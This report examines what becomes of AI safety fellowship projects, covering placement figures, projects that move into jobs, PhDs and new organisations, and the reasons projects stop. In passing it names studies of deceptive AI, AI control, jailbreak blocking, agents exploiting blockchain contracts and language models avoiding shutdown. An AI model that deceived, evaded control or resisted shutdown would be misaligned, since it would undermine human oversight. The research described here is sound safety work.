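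A preprint on continuing piano pieces came out in September 2025, only weeks after the program, and one on how vision models handle spatial relationships followed in January 2026. The other two papers are about audio compression and about reducing false statements by language models. Only the paper on false statements is close to AI safety. The program covered open AI research in general, so it is useful evidence about how unpaid teams behave, but we can't use it to estimate how many safety projects such teams would finish.

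### SPAR's claims

SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints and that many mentors and mentees continue to work together. It doesn't seem to publish figures to support either claim.

The two claims are consistent. A SPAR team of four has between 260 and 1,040 hours in the program, at most about half of what a LASR team of the same size has. If most SPAR teams finish a paper, many must work past the official end or rely heavily on their mentor. Many mentors can continue the project more easily than their mentees, because it is close to their day job. For spring 2026, SPAR listed a project on monitoring chip production under an international halt to AI development, with a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one on making models more consistent, with a mentor from the UK's AI Security Institute. Either mentor could presumably finish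 the work after the mentees leave.

"Most" is also a high share. EleutherAI's volunteers had papers from at most a third of their projects after several months, and only five of the 27 teams at AI Safety Camp's tenth edition had one finished or submitted. SPAR may do better, since it has experienced mentors and counts preprints. It had more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so the claim implies more than 65 papers or preprints from that round alone. SPAR lists each project's title and mentor, so anyone could search for the papers.

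## Projects absorbed into jobs, doctorates and new organisations

Fellows without a grant can continue a project in their evenings and weekends, as paid work for an employer or university, or by starting an organization around it with their team. Some fellows who take jobs in AI safety continue the same project, with its original question and unfinished experiments. Others keep the wider agenda but start a new project on the same subject. Many bring only the skills they learned and the paper on their résumé.

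### What moves into the new post

One MATS project is unusually easy to trace because its code moved with it. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort, trained 12 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and released them in early 2024. A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into a few active "features", out of about 25,000 in Bloom's case. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something people can recognize. One of Bloom's features made the model more likely to produce the first names of presidents.

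Within a day of the release, a reader had found an error in one of the training methods, and Bloom admitted that the code was messy. The code then became a software package, *SAE Lens*. An early version of the package loads Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders with a tool of the same name as before, and its example settings still file results under "mats_sae_training_gpt2". Bloom later co-founded Decode Research, which now hosts the package.

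Jesse Hoogland was a MATS fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. According to MATS, this led Hoogland to help organize two conferences, which led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. Hoogland now runs Timaeus, an organization that works on this agenda. MATS doesn't mention Timaeus taking over any experiment from the fellowship.

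One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey told MATS that their new skills and workshop paper "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment", though the new employer may not have wanted more of the same research. Of the 106 responses MATS analyzed from its 2025 survey, 32 credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. None of the benefits MATS lists is about continuing the project.

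To find out what carried over from a fellowship project, someone could compare the fellow's final poster with their later work, looking for the same research question, code and co-authors. The research question matters most, but it is hard to check because titles change. Code is easier to trace, although people can use a package like SAE Lens for research unrelated to Bloom's original project. Co-authors are the weakest evidence on their own, since people who liked working together may choose a new topic.

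A 2024 LASR Labs project supervised by Bloom matches the published work in both question and authors. The four participants studied how autoencoders split a broad feature such as "math" into finer ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this splitting isn't robust. ML Anthology, a catalog of machine learning papers, lists the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and, with one more author, at the main conference in 2025.

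This paper is probably one of the three NeurIPS 2025 papers that LASR Labs advertises, which would leave at most two from its spring 2025 cohort. If half of that cohort's papers were accepted, it would have had at most about four teams, not six.

### Where the spring 2024 fellows went

MATS asked the fellows from its spring 2024 extension what they were doing about five months after it ended. Eighteen of the 36 answered.

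| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctorate | 22% | 4 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |
| Job at a technical safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |

These rows add up to only 15 people. Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS wrote that about 17% had found work at established organizations, which would be three people instead of the one listed here. The figures may differ because an established organization needn't be a safety organization. If three people had such jobs, the total would be 17, and adding the co-founder of Decode Research would make it exactly 18, so 17% is probably the better figure for jobs in general.

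The six independent researchers could choose their own topics, which gave them the best chance of finishing their projects if they could fund the work. But some fellows were doing independent research only while they looked for a permanent job, so a project still going in December could have stopped as soon as its author was hired.

The four doctoral students probably had more secure funding and several years ahead of them, but some may have been returning to a PhD whose topic was already settled. The three people without employment had time but no income, and probably little access to computing. MATS counted any paid position as employment, so these three could still have been working on their projects unpaid.

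Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do this and succeeded, though several had tried. One fellow got a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety. At least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

MATS's 2025 survey can't show whether later fellows did better, because its frontier-lab column almost certainly contains an error. The survey's percentages imply that 86 of the 106 respondents worked at a frontier lab and 101 at an AI safety organization, so at least 81 would have to count as both. Some jobs could, such as one on a lab's safety team, but MATS also lists all 18 respondents from the eighth cohort's extension as working at a frontier lab, when that extension had barely begun.

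### Staying with the mentor

A project moves most easily to the mentor's organization, because someone there already understands it and wants the answer. Cody Rushing, then an undergraduate, worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they try to. MATS reported that Rushing would continue this research into the autumn, and it now lists Rushing at Redwood. One respondent to the 2024 survey had been discussing research with their MATS mentor for almost two years.

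As a result of the program, Johannes Treutlein and Hubinger co-wrote a paper on the risks of AI models that make predictions. Treutlein then published a follow-up, clearly part of the same agenda, on how to reward honest predictions when the prediction itself can affect the outcome. Treutlein went on to a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and since 2024 has worked at Anthropic, stress-testing methods for aligning AI. That job is still alignment research, but it seems to belong to a different agenda.

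Some fellows continue working on the same subject under a new mentor. Naci Cankaya studied AI hardware and supply chains under different mentors at SPAR and MATS, and now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on ways to verify how people develop and use AI. Neither program would learn about all of this work if it tracked only its own project.

### Turning the project into a thesis

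A doctorate can extend a project from months to years. The alum who returned to Imperial College was trying to turn an idea from the MATS extension into a PhD project. Another, in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, told MATS they were "continuing research that emerged from my time at MATS."

The Oxford student was starting a degree, when topics are usually still open, but the Imperial student was already partway through one and had to fit the new idea into it. Changing direction mid-degree can be awkward. A third alum said that leaving for MATS to do work "completely unrelated to my phd" had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor. A supervisor may agree to a chapter on the fellowship project, or may reasonably want the student to return to the original thesis.

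Doctoral students also get job offers. One alum planned to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which studies "model organisms", AI models that researchers train to misbehave. Any fellowship project in the thesis would have stopped too, unless the new team wanted it.

### Organizations that grew out of fellowships

MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. MATS has had 446 fellows to date, so that is at most about 45 people. Some founded organizations together, so there are probably fewer organizations than founders, and only some of those organizations took over a fellowship project.

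Work on the code continued at Decode Research after Bloom, who first wrote it, left for the UK AI Security Institute. Curt Tigges, who had a research background, later decided to leave too. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder welcomed David Chanin's interest in taking on research there. The funder had asked Chanin, the first author of the LASR paper, to apply and paid for the proposal in full. Chanin had also worked on sparse autoencoders during a MATS extension, and added new training methods to the package.

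Bloom began with a study of GPT-2, but Decode Research now mainly provides tools for other researchers. Its package, *SAELens*, is in its sixth major version, and the first example loads autoencoders for one of Google's Gemma models instead of GPT-2. The original autoencoders were also on Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features. Its creator, Johnny Lin, is another Decode co-founder. He released the site's code and four terabytes of data so that others could continue the work if Decode closed (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin, 2025).

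MATS has credited Decode Research to two cohorts. Its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension counts a Decode co-founder among the extension fellows, while on a page about the next cohort, MATS lists Decode as a result of the summer 2024 program. Perhaps different co-founders took part in each. Either way, adding up the organizations from each cohort would count Decode twice.

The AI Standards Lab seems to have kept the people and the question from its camp project. Standards bodies need draft text whether or not a camp is running, so writing it may be easier to turn into an organization than an experiment, which can end once the team has its answer.

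A member of AI Safety Camp's team on modularity in neural networks wrote about two years after the camp that the research was essentially still continuing at Apollo Research, an AI alignment organization in London. The same person thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had been to a camp. This is better evidence that the agenda continued than that the project did, because it doesn't show whether the team was still using the original experiments.

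Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, credits MATS with bringing the founders together and told the program that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. By his account, founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them get to know people and watch their research progress without committing to anything. His explanation does not rely on his own fellowship work, a series of forum posts on interpretability. AI Safety Camp can therefore claim credit for some of Apollo's research and MATS for Apollo's existence, but these claims don't show how many fellowship projects continued there.

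### Fellowships run by employers

A company that runs its own fellowship can hire people whose work it already knows. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in its fellows program since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later worked full-time on AI safety at the company. By contrast, nobody in the spring 2024 MATS extension who aimed for a job at a frontier lab clearly got one. But hiring has changed since then, and Anthropic can choose fellows with future jobs in mind.

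Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. This figure is more useful than most because it excludes papers from later jobs. In one of the earlier cohorts, over 80% produced papers, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The overall figure may be lower partly because some fellows haven't had time to publish. The program has also been shortened to four months, from the six planned for the first cohort. Anthropic aimed for every fellow in that cohort to write a paper as first or joint first author.

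Anthropic mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who then choose and shape their projects. The company is therefore more likely to want the work to continue, even if the fellow goes elsewhere. One fellow developed a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic says the method became a key part of the stricter safeguards it uses for some of its models.

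Independent programs can list the same project among their results. MATS and the Anthropic program both list a study of AI agents that exploited flaws in blockchain contracts, with $4.6 million at stake.

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, in which host organizations pitch projects to fellows. A careers team helps fellows find full-time jobs afterwards, and those who want to start an organization can get help with fundraising, hiring and operations. This support could help fellows continue unfinished projects, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives no count of organizations that have grown out of Astra projects.

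| Program | Placement figure | Reported continuation of research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic | No figure |
| Astra | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety | No figure |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to AI safety or security | "Many" stayed with their supervisors or do AI safety research in a PhD |
| MATS | 80% of alumni work in alignment, transparency or security | Individual stories, no rate |

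None of these programs reports how many fellows kept their topic. LASR Labs comes closest, but a former participant can work with the same supervisor on a new question, and a doctorate in AI safety can be about almost anything in the field. The other figures cover only placement. A program could find out by asking former fellows whether they are still working on the project, on something related, or on neither.

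### When a new job ends the project

A job in AI safety can end a fellowship project, just as a job in another field can. New employees usually work on their employer's priorities, and a half-finished paper may not be one of them. If it isn't, they have to find time for it outside work.

A few alumni have moved away from safety research. Three early MATS alumni told MATS they were working on AI capabilities. One was on a team at Anthropic that does pretraining, the large-scale initial training that gives a model most of its abilities. Another combined pretraining with alignment, and the third worked with safety-related startups at an incubator. A fourth alum had taken a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and still thought about alignment in their spare time, which is probably not enough to get a paper through review.

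Projects that continue at a new organisation can still be dropped when the people working on them move again. Thomas Larsen continued work from MATS at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now at the AI Futures Project. SAE Lens survived similar departures because other people used and maintained the code. An experiment that only one person understands is much more likely to stop when that person leaves.

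Confidentiality can also hide projects that continue inside a company. Anthropic's fellows mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, and their projects are meant to lead to public work. Employees can have access to unreleased models and internal data, and may need permission to publish. A former fellow could still be working on the same question even though a search for papers would suggest the project had stopped.

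## Why projects stop, and what is left of them

Some projects that stop giving public updates are continuing inside a company, but many have ended. Fellows rarely announce that a project has ended, let alone explain why. The best explanations come from a few organizers and researchers who wrote frankly about work that hadn't gone to plan. Some described fellowship projects, and others described work they did shortly before or after a fellowship.

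### No result yet

Dovetail is a small research group in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. In late 2024 it recruited four fellows for a program of about three months. They wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results, and two setting out ideas they hadn't yet formalized. They wrote no papers because, according to the organizer, they had no results to put in one.

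The fellows spent most of the three months getting up to speed, as had happened when the same organizer led an AI Safety Camp project. In three months, an experimental team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a coherent paper, even if the answer surprises them. The organizer thought agent foundations usually takes longer, but also accepted some of the blame. Each of the four fellows had a different project, which made the work hard for one person to follow, and they might have produced results in the time they spent on explanations.

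Working hours may matter as much as the subject. Dovetail's fellows earned $25 an hour and had cost about $24,000 in total by mid-February, or about 240 hours each. Twelve 40-hour weeks at MATS come to twice that, and some fellows there work much longer hours. Dovetail extended the fellowship by four months with the same people, so nobody had to start over.

Dovetail (2025) later won a grant from ARIA, a British government research funder, and offered ten-week fellowships that could be extended to a full year. One of the new fellows, Santiago Cifuentes, started in November 2025. By the end of January, Dovetail had scheduled a talk by him on extending a published theorem about which agents must contain a model of their world. Theorists can therefore make progress in three months, at least when they build on an existing theorem.

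PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in its first fellowship, in summer 2022, had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had become something other people could read within the 12 weeks. It suspected that academic incentives were partly responsible. Fellows sometimes aimed for something like a paper when a forum post would have let others criticize the idea much sooner.

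Some fellows had other reasons for not publishing: they were continuing the work and wanted to wait until it was more mature, or they had to consider whether publishing could be dangerous. Other projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research and might never have needed a public output. Outsiders can't distinguish a fellow who is still polishing a manuscript from one who has told the mentor everything useful and moved on. PIBBSS introduced its three project reports the following year.

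### Null results, and results somebody else already has

*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is a rare public list of abandoned work. It covers three projects the author did during a sabbatical, shortly before joining MATS.

In the first project, the author tested whether language models multiply numbers the same way they add them. Earlier researchers had found that models represent numbers partly as angles, like positions on a clock face, and use these angles to add. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so the author looked for angles that represented logarithms. One direction in the model's internal activity followed the logarithm of the number, but interfering with it had no significant effect, and the author found no sign of the angles. The author concluded that models probably multiply in some other way.

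Another project studied how small models memorize random facts. The models could store about two bits per parameter, which the author later learned was a standard result. In the last project, the author tested a new kind of sparse autoencoder that is much easier to train, and reduced its error by 10%. But the features it found didn't seem good enough to justify more time. The author could have continued all three projects but chose not to.

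Sometimes another team publishes a similar result first. At the tenth AI Safety Camp, a team found that simple classifiers were about as good at detecting deception as a language model acting as a judge. Apollo Research published a paper with similar results around the same time. According to AI Safety Camp, the camp team continued its experiments anyway. Two groups rarely run exactly the same tests, and agreement between them is useful evidence, although reviewers looking for novelty may value it less.

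Fellows waste less work if they find out before starting that someone else is already pursuing their idea. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) describes two promising ideas that would have been dead ends for this reason. Kane learned of the overlap by chatting with other fellows over dinner. The information probably wasn't online, so a fellow working alone at home might have discovered it only when the other paper came out.

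### Too much to do

Coordinal Research shows how a growing scope can cause a project to fail. It wasn't a fellowship project, but its founder had just finished MATS in the fall of 2024 and was doing follow-up work when the idea took shape. The plan was to build a platform that would run AI safety experiments automatically. The founder kept adding features, had a list of about 100 top-priority tasks, and rarely thought anything was ready to show. A friend who finally tried the app in February 2026 couldn't work out how to use it.

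Another part of the work had a clear target and went much better. In about a month, the system roughly tripled its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The founder later wished this work had started six to ten months earlier, because funders could have understood the scores. By 2026, newer AI models were matching those scores, and commercial coding tools had absorbed several of the platform's features. Fellows who keep expanding a project also risk being overtaken, because the field moves so fast.

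### Mentors with little time

Public accounts more often describe mentors who have too little time than mentors who quit. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent researcher interviewed participants and mentors from earlier camps. Most mentors had put in few hours, giving occasional advice and proofreading the final report while the teams made the decisions. Losing such a mentor probably wouldn't have ended the project.

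The camp then tried letting mentors choose the topics. In response to the interviews, an organizer said that at least half the teams still explored different angles from the ones their mentors had planned. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three were positive. A mentor has less reason to help finish the paper when the team has gone in another direction.

MATS fellows can depend much more on their mentors. Kane's week revolved around a Thursday meeting, where it sometimes became clear that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start". Without that meeting, a fellow could spend several weeks on a flawed experiment before noticing the problem.

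### Money, visas and dispersing teams

People doing experiments need money for computing as well as a stipend. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for computing in early 2026 and planned to double this for the next cohort. According to Kane, a few fellows who trained models with reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Kane once expected to pay for experiments out of a salary but no longer thinks this is realistic. Even the basic budget comes to $12,000 over 12 weeks, more than the median first grant to an AI Safety Camp project, so a former fellow with free evenings may still be unable to afford the missing experiments.

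Some projects stop when their fixed-term funding runs out. The AI Safety Field Building Hub, which did outreach to AI researchers and mentored newcomers, had about six months of funding from the FTX Future Fund. As the money ran out, it finished its existing projects and closed, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The Hub also described what it would do with new funding, which gave a later funder or team a starting point.

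Coordinal's founder concluded that a grant too small for the work may be worse than none, because it keeps people trying without letting them finish. This is plausible for a company that needs engineers and a lot of computing power. It fits research projects less well, since AI Safety Camp's standards team started with $10,000 and later raised far more.

I found no published case of a visa ending a fellowship project, but visas do make it harder to continue one. When MATS surveyed fellows at the end of its spring 2024 extension, 30% to 50% of the 16 respondents (about five to eight people) were worried about visas or location. MATS now wants to identify fellows with visa problems early, because they are at greater risk of having no job afterwards. Visas can also separate teammates, since they largely determine whether fellows spend the extension in Berkeley or London.

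Teams disperse more easily when they don't share a project. At the tenth camp, a group of ten studying how models represent features split into American and European subteams. The Americans mostly did individual projects and met weekly to discuss them. If one of them left, the others had no joint result to finish. Dovetail's organizer later thought that some of its fellows would have been equally happy working together on the same question.

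### What is left

A stopped project may leave a forum post, a recording of a talk, some code, an internal document or nothing.

A recording shows what the team thought on the last day, but other researchers can't run an experiment from it and may not find it in a search. It can still be a good way to pass on a research agenda. Abram Demski's team at the tenth camp recorded most of Demski's weekly lectures, edited some of them, and planned to put them on YouTube eventually.

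Code is more useful, but only if people can access it. One reader of the 2025 list of failed projects had worked on the same kind of autoencoder and wanted to see the author's code, but the repository was private.

Internal documents can be just as hard to reach. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025) says little about its author's later MATS project with Redwood Research, which involved building a test setting for AI control, because Redwood has a high bar for publication. A high bar saves readers from weak papers, but if a project stops before meeting it, the null results may never leave the organization.

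If nobody keeps track of projects, even the organizers may not know what is left of them. In spring 2023, students at Berkeley ran an early version of SPAR with about a dozen projects. Their retrospective, BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023), includes a list of three public write-ups, described as incomplete. The organizers did little to oversee projects during the semester and regretted that they couldn't tell which ones were going off track. SPAR later made reports compulsory because its organizers wanted every project to have "legible outputs", according to a listing for mentors, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*.

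### What makes a write-up useful

Someone who wants to take over a project needs to know what the team tried, what failed, where the code is and which experiment to run next. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post by a tenth-camp team, is a good example of such a record. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a model's internal activity perfectly, and the team wanted to know what the missing activity, or error, contains. When they removed the error from a part of a model that handles grammar, that part completely stopped working. Restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers made it work again.

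The team suspected that the error contains half-finished features spread across several layers. They got stuck before checking this, but outlined a smaller test for someone else to run. They also reported that another set of experiments was inconclusive. They addressed the post to other researchers studying the same errors and shared their code.

One reader of the team's partial results complained that the team hadn't defined its abbreviations, and had at first taken "SAE" to mean the Society of Automotive Engineers. Another reader suggested splitting the error into two parts and testing which one matters. The team wouldn't have received that suggestion if it hadn't shared its partial results.

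By contrast, another team at the same camp summarized its work in a single sentence about "conceptual and theoretical progress on efficient modelling and pattern learning" in simple environments. Anyone with an idea on this subject would have to ask the team whether they had already tried it.

The table compares these two with entries from the 2025 list of failed projects.

| Project | What was tried | What failed | Code | Next experiment |
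|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder errors, tenth camp | Explained | Explained | Shared | Outlined |
| Multiplication, 2025 list | Explained | Explained | Public | None, but reasons to doubt the idea |
| New autoencoders, 2025 list | Brief | Brief | Private when a reader checked | None |
| Pattern learning, tenth-camp summary | Topic only | Not stated | Not mentioned | None |

The multiplication entry is useful even without a next experiment, because it gives other people reasons not to spend a month on the same idea. It is only a few paragraphs long and links to a longer document and the code.

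Readers of the list objected that these weren't really failures, since most failed projects don't get as far as a write-up and code. One asked to hear about projects that had died earlier, and about embarrassing mistakes, which newcomers tend to repeat. The author called the next batch "minor" projects instead. A record of mistakes would be useful, though. Kane made some errors several times during MATS, had to rerun otherwise sound experiments, and regretted not keeping a log.

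### Handing work on

During the spring 2024 extension, some new MATS fellows were building on research by an earlier fellow, but at first nobody put them in touch. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. Three weeks, for example, would be a quarter of a 12-week main phase, and stipends for two fellows over that time would total $9,600 at the winter 2027 rate, excluding compute. The time saved is MATS's own estimate for a single case, but similar losses are hard to notice because fellows who never hear about earlier work can't report how much time it would have saved them.

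A better write-up might not have been enough here, because MATS thought the fellows had missed out on talking with the person who had done the research. MATS considered it feasible to introduce fellows to earlier researchers when the same research manager oversees both projects, but difficult to do so across whole cohorts. It suggested tracking past and current projects in more detail, and it expected mentors to point fellows to relevant work. A mentor who supervised the earlier project can do that easily, but a new mentor may know no more about that project than the fellow does.

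Programs have tried to make former participants easier to reach. MATS (2025) published an online gallery of talks and posters from its summer 2025 cohort, with a form for messaging each project's authors. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) links to summaries, outputs, recordings and contact details for its teams. Neither program seems to have reported whether anyone took over a project this way.

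Dovetail wanted its research group to be defined by an agenda rather than a particular set of people, so its organizer wrote a public wiki about the problems the group was working on, though he or she thought it should be about twice as long. The wiki may help new fellows start faster, but if they still need three months to learn the subject, it's usually easier to keep the existing fellows.

### Is stopping a loss?

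People who worry about stopped projects point to wasted effort. A member of the soft-optimization team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp estimated that its project had taken 12 to 15 person-weeks, while a critic had guessed 24. If such a project stops and nobody writes it up, another team may spend just as long reaching the same result. Null results are especially likely to be repeated when the idea is a natural one to try. For example, anyone who reads that language models add numbers using angles may wonder whether they multiply that way too.

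Others regard stopping as part of the design. Apart Research argues that people it lets go after a hackathon have still done some research and written a report, and that its staff can then concentrate on stronger projects. AI Safety Camp's organizers say they want people on the edge of the field to learn by doing and find out whether the work suits them, and that they don't optimize for papers.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews, estimates that 35% of the camp's value came from participants testing whether the work suited them, 30% from showing their ability to employers and collaborators, and only 15% from the research itself. These figures are one person's impressions, but an organizer agreed that they matched the first five camps. A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, compared the camp to an early educational program where, at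 worst, people find out that they dislike one type of research.

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, held over seven weeks in early 2022, is an extreme example of a program where research was secondary. Each participant was meant to have a project, but only one had a research project, so there was little research to continue afterward. The organizers couldn't promise mentors, so they had mostly advertised other kinds of work. Two participants were about to start PhDs and two wanted to change careers, and the organizer thought a research project would distract them from planning their next steps. In the organizer's view, the program's main success was getting two people who had been interested in AI safety to start doing something about it.

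The training argument is strongest when participants leave with something to show. The person who wrote the 2025 list started those projects to learn, then got into MATS. Apart reports that Sami Jawhar joined METR, an organization that tests AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. These are success stories, so we can't infer from them what usually happens. But they suggest that a project can help someone's career even if nobody continues it. If nearly a third of a camp's value comes from showing ability, a project that leaves nothing public also loses much of that value.

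Whether stopping frees people for better projects depends on when they stop. Kane's team at MATS spent about five of its 12 weeks on small trial experiments before settling on a project, so an idea that failed in the third week left plenty of time for a better one. A fellow who gives up a month after the program ends may put the time saved into a new job, but the mentor's time and the stipend have already gone into the old project. Apart stops most projects after a weekend, before it has spent much on them.

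So stopping early is often sensible, and the strongest complaint is about fellows who stop without reporting what they tried. They don't have to turn every abandoned experiment into a paper. Dovetail's organizer thought papers based on its unfinished work would mostly waste readers' time, and was probably right. But the 2025 list shows that a few paragraphs and a link to the code are enough to tell others what didn't work, which adds little work to a project that has already taken 12 person-weeks.

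### Why there is no abandonment rate

To calculate how many projects stop, a program would have to list every project it started, wait a fixed time, and ask whether anyone was still working on each one. Published figures usually lack at least one of these steps.

EleutherAI reports that two of its 12 projects stopped early, but it doesn't say why, or how many of the other ten stopped after the summer. AI Safety Hub (2023) covers all five projects from its program that summer, which was unpaid because money was short. Three groups had workshop papers at the time of the report. LASR Labs now puts the 2023 figure at four out of five, apparently for the same cohort, so at least one project that was unfinished then had not been abandoned. Five projects are too few to establish a general rate, and a program built around writing a paper isn't typical.

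PIBBSS decided not to evaluate its 2022 projects individually, partly because so much of the work was still unpublished. The 2025 list of failures includes only projects that "still have something to say", so it omits the projects that matter most for estimating an abandonment rate.

Some projects change, which makes it hard to say whether they stopped. According to BASIS, one team at Berkeley planned to study whether agents trained by reinforcement learning would evade shutdown. The supervisor and two others then published a paper on whether language models avoid shutdown in written scenarios. If this was the same project, it would be recorded as a success in a count of papers but as stopped in a count of original experiments.

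Of the 32 projects offered at the tenth AI Safety Camp, two reported weak results and no plan to continue, 14 had no finished paper and gave no plan, and five had no published summary. Even if every team that planned to continue did so, the share that stopped without finishing a paper could be anywhere from 6% (only the first two) to 66% (all 21).
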